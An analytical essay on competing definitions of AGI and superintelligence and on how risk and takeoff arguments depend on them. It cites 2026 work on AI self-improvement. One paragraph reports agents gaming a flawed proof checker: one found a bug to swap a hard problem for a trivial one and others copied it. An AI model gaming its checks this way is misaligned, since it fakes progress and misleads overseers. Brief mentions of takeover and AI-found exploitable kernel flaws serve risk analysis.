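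Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. The abilities of current systems are very uneven. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues cite AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, and AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet when the research group METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, the model reached 80% reliability only on software tasks that take a human expert up to about three hours.

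At some tasks, AI can match people but not surpass them. A careful person already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. One breakthrough might also improve several weak abilities at once, so that AI matches people at every task sooner. But if progress stays uneven, a forecast for "every task" gives the end of a long period in which AI overtakes people at one task after another, and many of the consequences will come earlier.

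### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which Hassabis had warned against.

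Brockman answers none of the five questions in his remarks, so no test could show that he is wrong. He could have taken a target from OpenAI's own charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and people could then have checked Astra against it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes a framework for judging claims that AGI exists. It tests a strong version of the claim, that AI already matches a well-educated adult, against the results of Hendrycks and colleagues. The claim fails because matching an adult requires reaching the adult's level across the whole profile of abilities, and the systems they tested had large gaps, especially in long-term memory.

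That verdict covers GPT-5 and earlier models. Astra came out about a year later, so someone would have to run the tests again to find out whether it passes. Genewein and colleagues set a lower standard, requiring only the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but they still judged the models of 2026 "not yet general enough". Neither standard would support a claim that AGI in Yampolskiy's sense has arrived.

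### Does AI already beat everyone on average?

Yampolskiy himself argued in 2020 that "modern AI is already smarter than any human is" if one uses Legg's definition of intelligence and averages performance across all possible problems. He called this claim "somewhat controversial". He reasoned that a person can learn only a few domains and can't copy skills from other people, whereas an AI could in principle combine every skill that any program has. The machines of 2020 could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. He argued that a single agent with all of these abilities would outperform any individual on average.

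No such agent existed in 2020, so the argument was about a system that someone might build. General-purpose models have since combined many of these skills, which makes the condition more plausible. The average is a more serious difficulty, because it depends on how much weight each problem gets.

Take an invented test with five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Equal weights | Weights favouring tasks 1–3 |
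| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 72 |
| AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 63 |

With equal weights, the AI wins by 72 to 48. Suppose instead that the first three tasks are common and important, so each gets a weight of 0.3, while the other two get 0.05 each. The human then scores $0.9 \times 80 = 72$ and the AI scores $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 90 = 63$, although neither one's abilities have changed. The human scores higher whenever the first three tasks together carry more than 9/11 of the weight, or about 82%.

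Yampolskiy's sentence conflates two averages that give different results. The claim is unproven under Legg's average, which gives more weight to simpler environments, because nobody has worked out how people or current AI systems would score. It is false under an equal average over all possible problems, because the No Free Lunch theorem implies that every learner gets the same score.

He tries to avoid the theorem by pointing out that an AI could contain many algorithms and choose between them. But a rule for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem covers it too. In the earlier two-box example, an agent that knows both strategies still has to open one box first, and on average over the four equally weighted arrangements, it does no better than an agent that knows only one.

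It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that a single AI system can now do more kinds of tasks at a useful level than any one person can. Anyone can check this by listing the tasks, without averaging over all possible problems.

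## Checking risk arguments that depend on the word AGI

An argument fails if one of its words changes meaning between steps, an error called equivocation. This error is easy to make with "AGI" because people use the term both for a machine that matches an average adult and for one that can learn things no human can. A reader can check an argument by replacing "AGI" with its definition in every premise and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

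Take this example:

1. AGI is due by 2030.
2. AGI cannot be controlled.
3. So by 2030 there will be AI that cannot be controlled.

The argument is valid if "AGI" means the same thing throughout. But someone defending the first premise will probably cite forecasts of human-level AI, such as Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029, and someone defending the second will probably describe a machine far more capable than its makers. With those meanings substituted, the premises become "human-level AI is due by 2030" and "superintelligence cannot be controlled". The argument then needs a third premise, about how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, to support any conclusion about 2030.

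Using "AGI" in one sense throughout makes the argument valid again, but one premise then needs new support. If "AGI" means human-level AI, the speaker has to show that people couldn't control a machine about as capable as themselves. If it means superintelligence, the speaker needs a forecast of superintelligence.

Such forecasts exist, but "superintelligence" needs the same check. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030. Genewein and colleagues would place a system that only equalled experts between AGI and superintelligence. According to Patel's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence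 "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year. A premise about control might hold for one of these thresholds but not another.

People discussing AI timelines may also be predicting different events, so their dates may not be interchangeable. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several such events, including the first system with a given ability, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death.

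### Hard takeoff "from definitions"

The missing premise in the example is about takeoff, AI researchers' term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is a very fast one. Yampolskiy writes "HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI", where SAI stands for superintelligence, and concludes that the debate about takeoff speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions".

Yampolskiy's argument that AGI and superintelligence are the same draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described three forms of superintelligence. One works like a human mind but faster, another consists of many minds working together, and the last can do things that humans can't. Yampolskiy argues that an AGI could do all of this.

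The takeoff debate is about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030. Takeoff is hard if superintelligence arrives in 2031 and slow if it arrives in 2060. Yampolskiy's definition fits both cases because it only gives superintelligence a second name, AGI. If AGI and superintelligence are the same, no time passes between them, but the 2030 starting point is human-level AI. Yampolskiy also believes that humans are much further from AGI than AGI is from superintelligence, which, if anything, is a reason to expect a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

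It is also doubtful that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. A system could far surpass people in nearly every domain and still be unable to learn one task that some other machine can learn. That system would be a superintelligence but not an AGI in Yampolskiy's sense. Conversely, an agent that can learn anything might still learn slowly, or need so much hardware that nobody could run a second copy.

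Genewein and colleagues treat AGI and superintelligence as separate points on a continuum. Their AGI is only at the median human level. Their superintelligence must reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and must finish in about a tenth of the time. Beyond both is AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, which real systems can only approximate. Yampolskiy cites Marcus Hutter's work on universal AI when he defines a general agent, so his AGI is closer to AIXI than to a superintelligence. AIXI's score is a weighted average across environments, and other agents can beat it in particular ones.

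Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate together:

- **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. Multiplied together, these give growth in "effective compute" of roughly tenfold a year.
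- **New methods.** Researchers replace the current approach of training large neural networks on huge datasets. Nobody can forecast this with any confidence.
- **Collectives.** Many human-level systems divide up work as a company does. Unlike employees, they can be exact copies and can share what they learn directly.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further.

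The last route could be explosive. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and each later one of the same size takes half as long as the one before. The times (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) never add up to more than 24 months, so progress would have no limit within two years. If each improvement instead takes a quarter longer than the last because the easy ideas have gone, progress slows even though AI is doing the research. Physical systems can't grow without limit, so Genewein and colleagues expect even an explosive process to level off, but they don't know where.

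They list seven things that might slow progress: shortages of data, rising costs, limits of neural networks, research getting harder, dependence on human concepts, a lack of good tests, and deliberate restraint. They also give reasons why each might matter less than it seems. For example, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if AI systems could do the work and effective compute grew tenfold a year, 18 times as many of them could run at the same cost after about 15 months. The AI systems would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips.

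The lack of good tests may be harder to overcome. AI that improves itself needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement, and a flawed test rewards the wrong changes. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. If a self-improvement process relied on a checker like that, the AI could appear to improve rapidly when it was only learning to cheat.

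Genewein and colleagues conclude that recursive self-improvement might explode, fizzle out or do anything in between. No definition of AGI narrows that down.

### The November 2026 debate on self-improvement

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It became a practical question in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed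 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

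Even if the pace has doubled, that is far from a hard takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil described the kind of explosion at issue as something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. It would come from a "software-only singularity", in which better AI makes much better use of a fixed stock of computers to do AI research, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

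Patel argues that AI only has to become very good at AI research, because general improvements will follow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems (famous open problems in mathematics) but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. One critic replied that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't cheat, which is the same problem as the faulty proof checker. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose often work for others. For example, researchers developed the transformer, the basis of modern language models, for translation.

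Lambert had already argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. These writers disagree about how strongly AI speeds up research, how quickly the research gets harder and whether anyone can measure the results. Yampolskiy's definition doesn't settle these disagreements. Anyone who wants to supply the missing premise in the 2030 argument first has to show that their side of this debate is right.

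### Can AGI in Yampolskiy's sense exist?

An argument that uses Yampolskiy's definition also assumes that a machine can meet it. If predicting sequences counts as a task, there is a short proof that no computer program can meet the definition in full. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a version of the proof, and the idea goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

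Let $p$ be any program that sees the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. Now build a sequence by running $p$ at every step and writing down the opposite of its prediction:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n)$$

By construction, $p$ gets every digit of the sequence wrong. But another program can get every digit right by running $p$ and flipping each answer. Another agent can therefore perfectly do a task that $p$ can never learn.

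For example, let $p$ guess 0 first and then always guess the previous digit in the sequence. The rule then produces 101010…, which defeats $p$ even though a child could continue it. More sophisticated programs fail on more complicated sequences, but each fails on at least one. Making the guesses random doesn't help much, because the rule can always choose the digit to which $p$ assigns the lower probability, and $p$ then does no better than a coin toss.

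The second program had the answer built in, so one could object that it hasn't learned anything. But Legg also shows how a program can learn such sequences from data. The program runs every program up to a certain length, drops those whose output doesn't match the digits so far, and predicts with one that is left. A learner of this kind that is only slightly more complex than $p$ can learn the sequence that defeats $p$. There are sequences it can't learn either, but a more complex learner can learn those.

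Yampolskiy has two possible ways out. He limits an AGI's domain to what is "efficiently learnable", which might seem to exclude contrived sequences. But flipping a digit takes almost no time, so if $p$ is fast, the program that defeats it is nearly as fast. Legg notes that the result still holds when computing time counts. An AGI could cover every task that other agents learn within some limit on size and time, but only by exceeding the limit itself. That machine would be general compared with smaller ones, not with every possible agent. (The largest machine that could ever exist might again be an exception.)

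His other workaround, letting an AI choose among many algorithms, fails here because the whole system is still one program, as it was with the No Free Lunch theorem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains what happens when the pool of algorithms includes every computable predictor. Each predictor gets a starting weight, and those that predict well gain influence. Loss is measured in bits, so giving the actual digit a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and giving it 1/4 adds two. If a predictor starts with weight $w$, the pool's total loss never exceeds that predictor's loss by more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, that limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

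This pool is very close to what Yampolskiy wants, but no computer can run it. If one could, the pool would itself be a computable predictor, and a sequence made by flipping its predictions would defeat it. So a predictor that does about as well as every computable one cannot itself run on a computer.

Taken literally, an argument that starts "AGI in Yampolskiy's sense is coming" has a false premise, because no program can learn everything. This is little reassurance about superintelligence, since failing on a sequence designed to defeat it doesn't make a machine that outperforms every scientist, general and hacker safe. But superintelligence may be possible, which is another reason not to equate it with AGI in Yampolskiy's sense.

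### Danger from a few abilities

Yampolskiy makes a much better argument when he writes that AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, and that being better than humans "in a few strategic domains" is enough.

An AI could threaten computer security even if it was useless at everything else. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel while looking for ones that let a user with limited access take full control of a machine. Human experts find such flaws too, but the AI was valuable because it found so many without supervision. An attacker could use the same skill to break into computers.

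None of this depends on whether humans are general intelligences. An AI that found flaws faster than people could fix them would be a threat even if people could learn every possible task. And if there are tasks people can't learn, that alone doesn't make AI dangerous, since many of them, such as memorising a trillion coin tosses, give no power over anyone.

But "enough" is too strong. The Linux system also drafted patches, so its skill could help defenders as much as attackers. Narrow superiority causes harm only if the defences fail and either someone misuses the AI or the AI itself pursues a harmful goal. Arguments about risk need evidence for those conditions too.

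Yampolskiy adds that once AI can learn a domain, it will quickly go from below human level to far above it. Mathematics fits this well. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by late 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. By his account, video editing doesn't fit yet.

AI research may be the most strategic domain, because if Patel is right, an AI system that was superior at it would soon become superior at everything else. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, uses the term "superhuman AI researcher" for a system that can take over AI research, whether or not it is good at other work. A risk argument can start from such a system without mentioning AGI.

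### Merging humans with AGI

Some people hope that humans will keep up with AGI by merging with machines, for example through brain implants. Yampolskiy replies that human-level intelligence adds nothing to an AGI, so the human part of a cyborg will become a "useless bottleneck" and eventually lose control.

The first part follows from his definition. If an AGI can learn every task a human can, the two together can learn only the tasks the AGI can learn alone. But adding a human can still increase the amount of work done, just as two identical workers can do the same kinds of job as one but get more done. A human partner stops being useful only if looking after the human takes more work than the human contributes.

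Yampolskiy also assumes that people would merge with AGI to add ability. They might instead want to choose its goals or share in its benefits, and a human who contributes no skill could still do both. The human would be removed only if someone or something wanted the extra speed and had the power to act on it. The definition of AGI doesn't supply that motive, though competition between companies or armies might.

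Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as a system that performs about equally well with or without the help of a large group of humans. They decided against this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it sets a higher bar than beating huge teams of experts, perhaps a much higher one if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also note that even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. Yampolskiy takes human obsolescence to be true of any AGI, while Genewein and colleagues treat it as a further stage that a superintelligence might not have reached.

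### Other conclusions from similar premises

LeCun agrees with Yampolskiy that human generality is an illusion, but he doesn't think people should be alarmed. "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate," he said on the podcast that started his dispute with Hassabis. The Decoder reports his view that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable than them. The claim that human generality is an illusion no more supports his conclusion than it supports Yampolskiy's. He is right that ability and motive are separate, but a person who uses an AI to attack others can supply the motive. His point therefore doesn't answer the argument from a few strategic abilities.

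In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think that any way of combining performance across so many goals and environments into one score is arbitrary. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, and they propose dropping all three categories.

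Yampolskiy accepts part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. He writes that humans and other animals are general in overlapping sets of domains, and that neither can do everything the other can. But his formula "HLAI ≤ AGI = SAI" still ranks AI on a single scale. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, AI may never pass through a stage at which it is humanlike overall. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. They share the philosopher Susan Schneider's worry that anyone who waits for a humanlike machine as a warning of superintelligence may miss the arrival of a very capable system that doesn't resemble a person.

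Their view also makes the phrase "intelligence explosion" problematic, since a quantity can grow exponentially only if it can be measured on a scale. This problem leaves most of the November debate unaffected, because its participants can ask how fast AI improves at AI research, or how long AI takes to find a security flaw, without ranking minds by overall intelligence.
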